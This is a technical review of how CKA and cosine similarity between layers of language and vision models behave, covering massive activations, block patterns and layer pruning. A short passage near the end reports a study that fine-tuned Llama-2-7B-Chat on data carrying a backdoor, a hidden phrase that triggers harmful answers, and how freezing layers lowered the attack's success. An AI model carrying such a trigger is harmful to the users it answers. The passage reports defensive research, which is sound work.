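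Averaging each text's token representations into one row changes the prediction. If every text has the same length and exactly one token with massive activations, that token shifts every row by nearly the same vector, which centering subtracts. In LLaMA2-7B, centering doesn't remove the shift completely, because the largest activation varies between texts by about 5% of its value. Centering also fails to cancel the shift when the number of these tokens differs between texts, as it can in Mistral-7B.

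In the vision transformer CLIP ViT-L, Sun and colleagues found massive activations from layer 13 of 24 onward, in patches whose position differed from image to image. The MAE version of ViT-L had none. One of its coordinates was large for every token, but centering removes any value that all tokens share.

### One component or two thousand

Measurements of variance fit this account in only some language models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded residual-stream vectors for English words and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

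| Model | Coordinates | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

In the first three models, a single component explains at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer. If two layers share such a component, their CKA is at least 0.988, even if their other components are unrelated. Li and Subramani did not check whether the component is the same from layer to layer. It probably is, because the collapse coincides with extreme activations, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and such values tend to stay in fixed coordinates.

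Llama-3.1-8B needs 240 components to explain half the variance, and its largest activations are only 30 to 40, yet Sun and colleagues found massive activations in LLaMA3-8B. The choice of tokens may explain the difference. Li and Subramani recorded only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so their sample would miss any massive activations on a special marker at the start of the input. In a model without such a marker, the sample would include them if a sentence started with a noun. Some of the contrast between model families in the table may therefore reflect whether each tokenizer adds a marker at the start of a text.

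Not every high score in a language model comes from massive activations. In rows like those from Llama-3.1-8B, no single component is large enough to dominate the score, so high scores between layers would have to come from many directions.

### Checks before interpreting a block

The check that takes the least compute is to report the first principal component's share of the variance, or the effective dimension, for every layer. An effective dimension near 1 throughout a block means the CKA scores inside it reflect a single direction.

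If so, several corrections are possible. The table below shows what each would do to two layers whose ordinary tokens are unrelated, so an index of those tokens' similarity should be 0. The texts have 128 tokens, the ordinary tokens vary equally along 50 directions, and the massive tokens are 100 times longer and all point the same way. The calculation assumes a very large sample.

| Correction | First token massive | First token and one period massive |
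|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Debiased estimator | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drop the first token | 0 | 1.00 |
| Scale every vector to length 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Remove the top component | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the first token works for LLaMA2-13B but not for models that also have massive activations on punctuation. It is safer to drop every token that meets Sun and colleagues' definition at any layer, and to drop it from all layers so that the rows still match. These tokens have to be dropped before centering. If one massive token in 128 remains and R = 100, the mean is 0.78 times as long as an ordinary vector, and subtracting it shifts all the ordinary tokens in the same direction. Sample-wise cosine similarity between unrelated layers would then be about 0.38 instead of 0.

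*Scaling every vector to length 1* is well justified in transformers, because each sublayer normalizes its input anyway. But massive and ordinary tokens still point in different directions after scaling, which matters when the dominant inputs are common. Nguyen and colleagues counted 14 dominant images in a batch of 128 in one wide image network. Under the table's assumptions, scaling would leave a CKA of 0.37 in that case. This fits their results, since normalizing the vectors weakened the blocks, but the blocks disappeared under every kernel only after the dominant images were removed.

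*Removing the top component* works for massive tokens at any position, provided they point in one direction. But it can also remove real content, such as the answer to a classification task in a fine-tuned encoder. Comparing the map before and after removal is more informative than reporting only one.

*Debiasing* does not remove the effect of a dominant component, and both studies of blocks in image networks used the unbiased estimator. Debiasing matters more after one of the other corrections, because removing a dominant component raises the effective dimension, which increases the small-sample bias. A researcher who removes the massive tokens but keeps the ordinary estimator could easily mistake that bias for a remnant of the block.

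## Similarity maps of large language models, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, researchers drew CKA maps of decoder language models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, mapped Pythia, a family of models of increasing size. Usama and Jung covered thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, compared a Qwen model with a Llama model. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* contains a map of LLaDA, which instead generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps.

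The studies filled their activation matrices very differently:

| Study | Models | Rows | CKA estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters | Text from the Pile, Pythia's training data | Unbiased, in batches |
| Usama and Jung | Thirteen models from six families | 512 web texts, each averaged over 128 tokens | Ordinary |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 averages of tokens from 200 chat samples | Ordinary |
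| *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Individual tokens from ten maths problems | Ordinary |

With only 32 rows, unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 25 would score about 0.44. The scores from the Qwen and Llama comparison are therefore more useful for comparing layers than as absolute values.

### Three groups of layers in Pythia

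In Pythia-6.9B, similarity declines gradually as layers get further apart, as expected when each layer adds its output to its input. Brown and colleagues also found three groups of layers: the first three, the final layer, and all those in between. Similarity scores are higher within groups than between them.

The middle group's high scores may come from the single component that dominates this model's middle layer in Li and Subramani's data. The unbiased estimator does not remove this effect.

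Brown and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different sizes. The early layers were similar across sizes, possibly because every model must first join word pieces into more useful units. The intermediate layers of the 1B and 1.4B models also resembled those of the 6.9B model. But Pythia-2.8B's intermediate layers had low similarity scores with every other Pythia model of at least a billion parameters.

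Pythia-2.8B has an early group of two layers instead of three, and parts of its architecture depart from the family's scaling pattern. The researchers suggest that its features diverge from those of the other models very early. Its benchmark results still follow the family's trend, so its low similarity scores don't correspond to any obvious difference in ability.

Extreme activations could also explain Pythia-2.8B's low similarity to other models. If two models both have them on the first token of a text, CKA is near 1 regardless of the other tokens. A model with extreme activations on different tokens, or with none, would score low against both. Nobody has shown that Pythia-2.8B differs in this way, but repeating the comparison without the tokens that have extreme activations would test it.

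### How Pythia's layers settle during training

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used CKA to follow the same family through training. In five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they compared the output of each attention and feed-forward sublayer at successive checkpoints with its output at the end of training. The inputs came from the last batch of training data.

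After 20% of training, the average score in the 2.8B model was 0.8 for feed-forward outputs and 0.7 for attention outputs. In the two smallest models, it was around 0.5. Earlier layers settled before later ones at every size, the same order that Raghu and colleagues had found with SVCCA in 2017. The larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers settled early.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that layers whose output weights used a larger share of the available dimensions tended to settle earlier. The correlation fell from 1.00 in the smallest model to 0.73 in the largest for attention, and from 0.63 to 0.11 for feed-forward sublayers. The smallest model has only six layers, so its perfect correlation is limited evidence. The researchers stress that they did not test whether one property causes the other.

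All these measurements concern the updates that sublayers add to the residual stream. They show when each sublayer's contribution settles, but not when the three groups of layers in the stream appear.

### Counting similar pairs

Usama and Jung count two layers as similar if their CKA is at least 0.8, and report 3.6 to 15.9 times as many similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. They conclude that redundancy between layers is not mainly local. But most pairs in any map are non-adjacent, as in the earlier counts for Qwen2.5-7B. If every pair in a model with L layers were similar, the ratio would be (L − 2)/2.

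The table compares their counts with the number of pairs available.

| Model | Layers | Similar adjacent pairs | Similar non-adjacent pairs | Ratio | Ratio if all pairs were similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 (100%) | 12.0 | 12 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 (93%) | 15.9 | 17 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 24 | 23 of 23 | 236 of 253 (93%) | 10.3 | 11 |
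| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 27 of 27 | 327 of 351 (93%) | 12.1 | 13 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 (81%) | 12.1 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 34 of 35 | 336 of 595 (56%) | 9.9 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 25 of 27 | 138 of 351 (39%) | 5.5 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 (39%) | 6.1 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 (36%) | 4.8 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 128 of 595 (22%) | 4.0 | 17 |
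| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 37 of 39 | 158 of 741 (21%) | 4.3 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 (19%) | 3.6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 | 200 of 1,081 (19%) | 4.3 | 23 |

SmolLM3-3B has the highest ratio, yet all of its adjacent pairs pass the threshold, compared with 93% of its non-adjacent pairs. In Gemma-2-2B, every pair passes, so its ratio of 12.0 depends only on the number of layers. In each of the other twelve models, an adjacent pair is more likely to be similar than a non-adjacent one, and in Qwen2.5-14B it is about five times as likely.

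The ratio of similar non-adjacent pairs to similar adjacent pairs can also be well above 1 when only nearby layers are similar. If the similar pairs in a 28-layer model are exactly those up to six layers apart, 27 are adjacent and 120 are not, a ratio of 4.4. Qwen2.5-7B has 26 and 125. The hypothetical pattern would arise if each layer added to its input an unrelated update 19% as long, with the same covariance shape. The counts for Qwen2.5-7B are therefore not evidence of special links between distant layers, although the arrangement of the pairs could be.

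The ratio also doesn't show how similarity between non-adjacent layers changes with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of non-adjacent pairs that are similar falls from 56% in the 3B model to 36% in the 7B model and 19% in the 14B model. Greater depth can't fully explain this, because the 3B model has more layers than the 7B model. In the Qwen3 family, the share is 39% in the smallest model and around 20% in the other three. Usama and Jung nevertheless infer from the 14B models that similarity between non-adjacent layers persists at scale.

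Small-sample bias also makes the threshold less strict than it appears. With 512 rows and an effective dimension of 500, a measured score of 0.8 corresponds to a true CKA of about 0.6. Usama and Jung varied the number of texts from 64 to 1,024 and found little effect on the compressed Qwen2.5-7B. But for that model their method groups layers by cosine similarity, which doesn't have this bias, so the test doesn't show how sample size affects the CKA counts.

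### Llama and Qwen

Across the models in the table, the share of pairs that pass varies much more for non-adjacent layers than for adjacent ones. At least 81% of non-adjacent pairs pass in the Llama, Gemma, SmolLM and StableLM models, compared with 19% to 56% in the Qwen models and Mistral-7B.

Goel and colleagues found a similar contrast in different data. They kept the 30% of tokens at which the model was least certain what would come next, and averaged these into the 32 rows. They placed boundaries at peaks in the distance between neighbouring layers' rows of the similarity map, where each row lists one layer's scores against all the others.

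By this measure, Qwen3-4B-Instruct divides into several compartments, including two large ones in the middle. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has similar scores throughout, except at its first and last layers. This roughly fits the pair counts for LLaMA-3.1-8B, in which 89 of the 465 non-adjacent pairs fail the threshold. If only the first and last layers were dissimilar to every layer not adjacent to them, 59 pairs would fail.

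The two studies used different texts and averaging methods, so their agreement suggests a real difference between these models. But part of that difference could still come from bias, because both studies used the ordinary estimator, which gives higher scores when the effective dimension is high. In Li and Subramani's data, the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B spreads its variance over far more directions than that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaging changes this spread, so it would be better to recompute both maps with a debiased estimator than to correct the published scores.

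Even a nearly uniform map doesn't mean that all layers arrange tokens in the same way. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, studied this arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. At each layer, they linked every token to the earlier token with the nearest vector, which produces a tree.
2. They listed all connected pieces of the tree that contain four tokens.
3. They calculated the share of these pieces whose four tokens are consecutive in the text.

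The share rises from the first layers to the middle of the network and then falls. It is lower when the input tokens are shuffled, so it depends on the natural order of the text. Sakajo and colleagues report similar trends in Qwen2.5 7B. The middle layers of Llama keep neighbouring tokens closer together than the early and late layers do, although most of these layers are similar as measured by CKA. The two results are compatible because a token's nearest neighbour can depend on fine details that contribute little to linear CKA.

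### Early and late layers that look alike

Usama and Jung report that the early and late layers of Qwen2.5-7B form one group, separate from the middle layers. If this is right, similarity to the early layers doesn't simply decline with depth, but falls in the middle layers and rises again in the late ones.

It isn't clear which layers belong to this group. The paper's introduction lists layers 0–2 and 19–27, while a later table lists 0–2 and 25–27. The first list has twelve layers, more than the seven in the largest group of the CKA partition, and the second has six, the same as the largest group of the cosine partition. The table also divides the model into six groups, although the method needs fourteen to halve a 28-layer model. Usama and Jung describe high scores between early and late layers in the CKA maps as well, but give no values.

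The pair counts limit this claim. Separating both ends of the model from the middle requires two boundaries, but only one of the 27 adjacent pairs scores below 0.8, so at least one boundary falls between two layers that are similar by the paper's threshold. Early–late pairs also can't account for most of the 125 similar non-adjacent pairs, since there are only 27 early–late pairs in the larger version of the group and 9 in the smaller.

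Usama and Jung attribute the pattern to normalization before each sublayer. This normalization lets the variance of the residual stream grow with depth, so the middle layers change the stream proportionally less, and the late layers then return to the region of the embeddings. But CKA is unaffected by uniform scaling, so growth alone cannot make early and late layers look alike, and saying that the late layers return to the embedding region only restates the finding.

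#### A component that appears and disappears

A dominant component in the middle layers could produce the pattern even if nothing else changed. Suppose the early layers have 50 directions of equal variance. The middle layers keep all of them and add a component that holds 90% of the total variance, and the late layers remove that component.

| Layers compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Early and late | 1 |
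| Two middle layers | 1 |
| Early or late and middle | 0.02 |

The map would show early and late layers that resemble each other and middle layers that resemble neither, although the original content is the same throughout. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative, has a profile that could produce such a map, because one component dominates its middle layer but not its first or last.

Averaging over tokens protects against this only if every text has the same number of tokens with massive activations. If that number varies between texts with a standard deviation of one, and these tokens' vectors are 100 times as long as the others, they account for about 99% of the variance of the averages, assuming the ordinary tokens are independent.

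Usama and Jung found that the top 5% of positions in Qwen2.5-7B accounted for only 14.2% of the variance, which is evidence against a component that comes from a few fixed positions. The measurement is less informative about massive activations on punctuation, because punctuation occurs at different positions in different texts. It is also a single figure for the whole model, so it can't show whether the middle layers differ from the early and late ones.

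#### The same words, shifted by one

Shared content could also make early and late layers look alike, and averaging may create this similarity rather than protect against it. Early layers mostly represent the current token, while late layers prepare the prediction of the next one. At any single position, these are different tokens. Over a text of 128 tokens, however, the early layers represent tokens 1 to 128 and the late layers represent predictions of tokens 2 to 129, so 127 tokens appear in both.

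Averaging representations over each text could greatly raise the CKA between an early and a late layer. Suppose the late layer represented the next token perfectly, in the same way that the early layer represents the current one, and successive tokens were independent. CKA between the two layers would be 0 for individual tokens, but (127/128)², or 0.98, for averages over 128-token texts. Real predictions are often wrong, and if half were right and the rest were unrelated to the text, the score for averages would fall to about 0.25. Wrong predictions usually still fit the topic, so the actual score would probably be higher. The scores would be the same if the late layer encoded its predictions in a rotated form, because CKA ignores rotation.

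One of the paper's measurements fits this explanation. Usama and Jung applied the model's output step to each intermediate layer and checked how often it gave the correct next token. Accuracy ranged from 0.02 to 0.78 within the group of early and late layers, even though these layers have similar text averages.

#### What the controls exclude

Usama and Jung repeated the grouping, originally done with one collection of 128-token web texts, on Wikipedia articles, computer code and mathematical papers. For Qwen2.5-7B, agreement with the original groups was at least 0.885, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. When the text length was varied from 64 to 512 tokens, agreement was at least 0.942. The groups therefore changed little with the type or length of text.

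These tests don't rule out either explanation, because both keep extreme tokens and the top component, and both average over the text. Using longer texts doesn't test the shift by one token either, since the overlap is almost complete at every length. The researchers applied token-level CKA to Qwen2.5-7B, but they report only the resulting compressed model's performance, not whether the early and late layers still formed a group.

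A map based on individual tokens, drawn with and without the extreme ones, would show whether the similarity remains. Comparing each token's vector in a late layer with the following token's vector in an early layer would test whether the late layers have shifted to representing the next token. If they have, this comparison should score higher than one that uses the same token in both layers.

Early and late layers do not always match. In Brown and colleagues' map of Pythia-6.9B, the first three layers have relatively low similarity to the final layer. The available maps do not support Usama and Jung's general claim that the similarity between early and late layers is a geometric property of the residual stream itself.

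### A smooth map in a diffusion language model

The map of LLaDA-8B-Instruct shows a strong diagonal, with nearby layers more similar than distant ones, and has no comparable groups. The researchers gave the model ten school maths problems, computed CKA at selected generation steps and averaged the maps.

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* also maps sample-wise cosine similarity, which shows the same gradual decline. Over all 64 steps, the average cosine between neighbouring layers is 0.930. Neighbouring layers in this model therefore preserve most of the direction of each token's vector, as well as the relations between tokens that CKA measures.

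The step from the embeddings to the first layer is an exception, with a noticeably lower cosine. The researchers attribute this to the first layer turning separate token embeddings into a representation of their context. Masked tokens may also contribute, because they all start from the same embedding vector and have no content of their own until attention brings some in from other tokens.

Since each row is a single token, a few extreme tokens in the middle layers should produce a bright block. The smooth map suggests that no such tokens dominate this sample, but diffusion models may still show blocks in other cases. The study also did not map an ordinary decoder on the same problems, so the smoothness may not be due to diffusion.

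### Features that recur and features that vary

High similarity between adjacent layers is the most consistent finding. In each of the thirteen models that Usama and Jung tested, at least 91% of adjacent pairs pass the 0.8 threshold. The LLaDA result shows that the finding can also hold without averaging and with an index that is sensitive to rotation.

Differences at the ends of the network are also common, but their extent varies. In Pythia-6.9B, the first three layers and the last one differ from the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first and last layers do, and in LLaDA, mainly the embeddings do. Dividing the layers into early, middle and late phases loosely fits some of these maps, but it fits Qwen3-4B-Instruct less well because the middle of that model contains two large compartments.

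The number and size of the groups depend heavily on the method, including the choice of similarity index. Usama and Jung set the number of groups in advance, according to how many layers they want to keep, so their partitions cannot show how many phases a model has. In SmolLM3-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, cosine similarity puts between 46% and 58% of the layers into one group. With CKA on the same texts, the largest group in each model contains between 22% and 29%.

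## Does high similarity mean that a layer does little?

Researchers have tested whether a high similarity score between a layer's input and output, such as 0.98, means that the layer hardly matters and the model could do without it. They have deleted information from a representation to see whether the index changes, and deleted whole layers to see whether the model still works.

### Deleting information from a representation

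In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) studied the last layer's activations in BERT base, a language encoder with 768 coordinates. They deleted the principal components, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict from the representation alone whether a sentence was positive or negative. With all the components present, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

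The comparison covered CKA, PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after rotating one representation as close as possible to the other. An index counted as detecting the damage once, by that index, the damaged representation was further from the original than the same layer of a BERT trained from a different random initialization was.

| Index | Components deleted before it reacted | Probe accuracy at that point |
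|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected a change only when about 23 of the 768 components were left. By then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Each index's detection threshold is based on its own scores for separately trained models, so part of the difference between indices may be due to their thresholds.

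The formula for CKA also predicts a slow reaction. If only the k components with the largest variances λᵢ remain, the score with the original is:

CKA = √(Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²)

For the Procrustes distance, with both matrices scaled to size 1, the corresponding quantity is √(Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ), which uses the variances instead of their squares. Suppose λᵢ, the variance of the i-th component, is proportional to 1/i. Keeping only the first 23 of 768 components then removes 48% of the variance, but CKA is still 0.99, while the Procrustes quantity falls to 0.72.

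Removing the largest component, by contrast, lowers CKA sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested this on synthetic data whose component variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. CKA fell from 1 to 0.27, and debiased CKA fell to 0.26. By the formula above, keeping only the largest component would leave CKA at 0.96.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt also measured how well each index tracks differences in accuracy. They took the most accurate representation in a collection of BERT representations as the reference, then correlated each representation's distance from it with how much less accurate that representation was. The table gives Spearman rank correlations.

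| What varies | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Probe on question answering (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and random start | Probe on sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and random start | Probe on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual test sentences (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

CKA does best when the representations come from different layers, which is the comparison a similarity map makes. But probe accuracy depends strongly on depth in these models, so any index that falls steadily with distance between layers would do well on this comparison. CKA does worst when a representation loses small components, and a layer that makes a small but important change is more like this case.

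### Deleting layers from classifiers

The earliest deletion experiments supported the common view that high similarity means a layer does little. In their 2020 study of wide and deep image networks, Nguyen and colleagues removed residual blocks from trained classifiers but kept the skip connections, so each removed block's input passed straight to the next block. Removals had little effect on accuracy where the similarity map showed a bright square, but reduced it more in networks without such a square.

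In the language encoders that Phang and colleagues fine-tuned, the top few layers formed a cluster of similar layers. Discarding them did not reduce performance on the task, even without further training.

Both results concern models that only have to produce one label per input. Once the label is easy to read from the representation, the remaining layers can change the rest of it a great deal without affecting accuracy. A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens at every position, so changes to its representations are more likely to hurt its predictions.

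### Removing the layers that turn vectors least

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, brought layer removal to large language models with a score called Block Influence:

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(h(l), h(l+1))

Each layer's score is 1 minus the sample-wise cosine similarity between its input and output. The method deletes the layers with the lowest scores and leaves the other weights unchanged. The table shows the results of removing about a quarter of the parameters without retraining.

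| Test | Llama-2-7B, full | Llama-2-7B, pruned | Llama-2-13B, full | Llama-2-13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

Pruning barely lowers the score on MMLU, the result people usually quote (the paper's text gives a drop from 54.7 to 52.2 for the 13B model). But the pruned 7B model can no longer summarize a text, so the MMLU score alone is not enough to show that a quarter of the model was redundant.

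Removing layers can also do damage that shows up in perplexity but not in MMLU accuracy. Men and colleagues removed layers step by step from a version of Llama-2-7B with weights stored at lower precision. With 27 of the 32 layers left, MMLU accuracy was 43.17%, the same as in the full model, but perplexity had risen from 8.03 to 11.42.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) scores a whole run of layers instead of single ones. Its angular distance is the angle between the last token's vectors before layer l and before layer l + n, divided by π. The procedure has four steps:

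1. Choose the number of layers to remove, n.
2. Compute the angular distance across every run of n consecutive layers.
3. Remove the run with the smallest distance and connect its input to the layer after it.
4. If necessary, retrain the model briefly to repair the damage, which the researchers call healing.

Healing substantially improved perplexity. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dropping the deepest layers except the last one, and they consider healing essential when using it.

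### How well the angle predicts the damage

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed each of the 28 middle layers of three language models in turn and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between how far a layer turned its input, as measured by cosine similarity, and the accuracy lost when it was removed was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The cosine score therefore accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy loss.

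Men and colleagues reported a positive relation between Block Influence and the perplexity after a layer is removed. Their comparison included the first and last layers, which are important and change their input a lot. Hinostroza and colleagues left these layers out, which may explain part of the difference.

OLMo's layer 16 is the clearest counterexample. It barely changes the direction of its input, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average and reduced the model to guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases, but even a useful ranking would often miss by a place or two, so the 93.8% figure is less damning than it sounds.

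The damage from removing a layer also depends on the task, while the cosine score barely changes between tasks, so no single similarity score can measure how much a layer does. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of programming problems. In Mistral, removing layer 23 improved accuracy on the mathematics set by about 25%.

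A poor choice of layers can also make a model look less redundant than it is. Gromov and colleagues found that performance on reasoning tasks dropped as soon as they removed layers, and concluded that such tasks need the deeper layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B, but chose which layers to remove based on the accuracy lost on each task's training examples. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, one of the reasoning tasks, stayed above 75% with 22% of its layers removed.

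### Merging and grouping similar layers

Later compression methods started from CKA maps. Xuan Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, saw blocks of similar middle layers in three language models and took them as a sign of redundancy. Working from the top of the model downwards, their method merges a layer with those below it by adding the differences between their weights to the weights of the top layer. It continues until the similarity between the merged model's final vectors and the original's falls below a threshold, then starts a new group.

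CKA motivated this merging method, but the method uses a cosine test on the whole model's final output to choose which layers to merge. With 20% pruning, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 66.8% to 61.9%, higher than with any of the five competing methods. With 35% pruning, it fell to 51.9%, slightly below two of them. Similar middle layers were therefore reasonable candidates for merging, but merging them still reduced accuracy.

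Usama and Jung used the whole similarity map to halve the number of layers. They kept the layer with the highest Block Influence from each of their groups of similar layers, then retrained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction PQ, training only the two thin matrices P and Q. With a rank of 16, which Usama and Jung use, the correction to a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix has 114,688 trainable numbers instead of 12.8 million.

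After this retraining, grouping gave lower perplexity than ShortGPT on twelve of the thirteen models, and the difference was statistically significant on ten. The exception was Mistral-7B, where perplexity was 13.4% higher. These results are only partly evidence about CKA, because the groups came from cosine similarity on nine models and from CKA on four. In a check after the fact, both sets of models would have done worse with groups from the other measure.

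Beating ShortGPT also doesn't mean that half the layers were dispensable. Qwen2.5-7B has a perplexity of 6.67 with all its layers, 44.92 after ShortGPT and 26.65 after grouping. With grouping, its MMLU accuracy fell from 71.4% to 54.8%, and the share of programming problems it solved fell from 48.2% to 29.8%.

CKA did less well in a comparison without retraining. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) removed from Qwen3-8B the layer that CKA ranked as most redundant, and perplexity rose by 9.6%. A second test exchanged the weights of pairs of layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the layer chosen by this test raised perplexity by only 2.5%. When three layers were removed, the increases were 24.3% with CKA and 10.2% with the exchange test. These figures come from one model, but they show that CKA missed layers whose removal would have raised perplexity less.

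### What retraining hides

The perplexities before and after LoRA show how much of the final result comes from retraining. Usama and Jung report both for several ways of halving Qwen2.5-7B. In the first three rows below, the method keeps the layer most similar to the rest of its group, and in the fourth it keeps the layer with the highest Block Influence.

| How the 14 layers were chosen | Perplexity before LoRA | Perplexity after LoRA |
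|---|---|---|
| Cosine groups, most typical layer | 288 | 35.01 |
| CKA groups, most typical layer | 1,481 | 48.92 |
| Equal blocks of neighbours, most typical layer | 56,191 | 99.63 |
| Cosine groups, highest Block Influence | 2,280 | 26.65 |
| ShortGPT | 176,657 | 42.53 |

All of these models were broken before retraining, and retraining changed their ranking. CKA groups start with a perplexity more than a hundred times lower than ShortGPT's but end with a higher one. The best final model starts with a perplexity eight times higher than that of the cosine groups in the first row. Some rows come from a single run, but initial differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

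Performance after retraining therefore measures how well the remaining layers can learn to replace what the model lost, not what the deleted layers did. Hinostroza and colleagues made this point by removing 25% of the layers at random and retraining, which worked about as well as choosing the layers carefully. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, choosing by accuracy scored 60.5 and choosing by cosine similarity scored 59.6. When they removed half the layers, the choice mattered more, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal.

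A model's recovery after losing a quarter of its layers is not evidence that a similarity index identified the right layers to remove.

### Drops in CKA and fine-tuning

Low scores between neighbouring layers may be more informative than high ones. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) averaged the CKA between each layer and its neighbours and looked for drops. They then fine-tuned the model, restored the original weights of a few consecutive layers at a time, and measured how much the loss increased. A large increase means that fine-tuning had changed those layers in an important way.

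In five chat or instruction-following models, the layers with the lowest CKA were usually the ones where restoring the old weights did the most harm. The rank correlations between CKA and harm ranged from −0.51 to −0.97 across five datasets. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no such tuning, they ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. Both measurements average over neighbouring layers, so they change smoothly with depth, and this makes strong correlations more likely to arise by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the same result in five models, but a shared trend from early to late layers could still contribute.

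Two interventions make the finding more convincing. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, training only the five layers with the lowest CKA reduced the loss faster than training only the five with the highest. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned this model on data containing a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers harmful answers. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time when all layers could change, 17.7% when the five highest-CKA layers were frozen, and 9.0% when the five lowest-CKA layers were.

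CCA applied to the three largest principal components mostly dropped at the same layers as CKA, so drops in CKA mark places where the main directions of variation change. Freezing the high-CKA layers halved the attack's success, so these layers took part in learning the backdoor despite their high scores.

### Why a small change can matter

A layer can do something essential while barely changing the residual stream. Suppose the stream varies along 100 directions, each with a variance of 1. A layer then computes the answer to a yes-or-no question and writes it as +1 or −1 along a new direction in which nothing else varies.

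| | CKA between input and output | Typical cosine | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 directions only | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| With a further direction holding 95% of the variance | 0.9999999 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |

In both cases, a later layer can read the answer without error, and the answer would be missing without this layer. The dominant direction only makes the new direction harder to detect with a similarity index.

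Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can be essential however little it changes the representation. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs, one can build a transformer that classifies every example correctly but gets every example wrong if its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer's score can be arbitrarily close to zero. In this construction, later layers amplify the small change, while other layers make large changes that don't affect the answer. The construction is a worst case, but OLMo's layer 16 suggests that trained models can come close to it.

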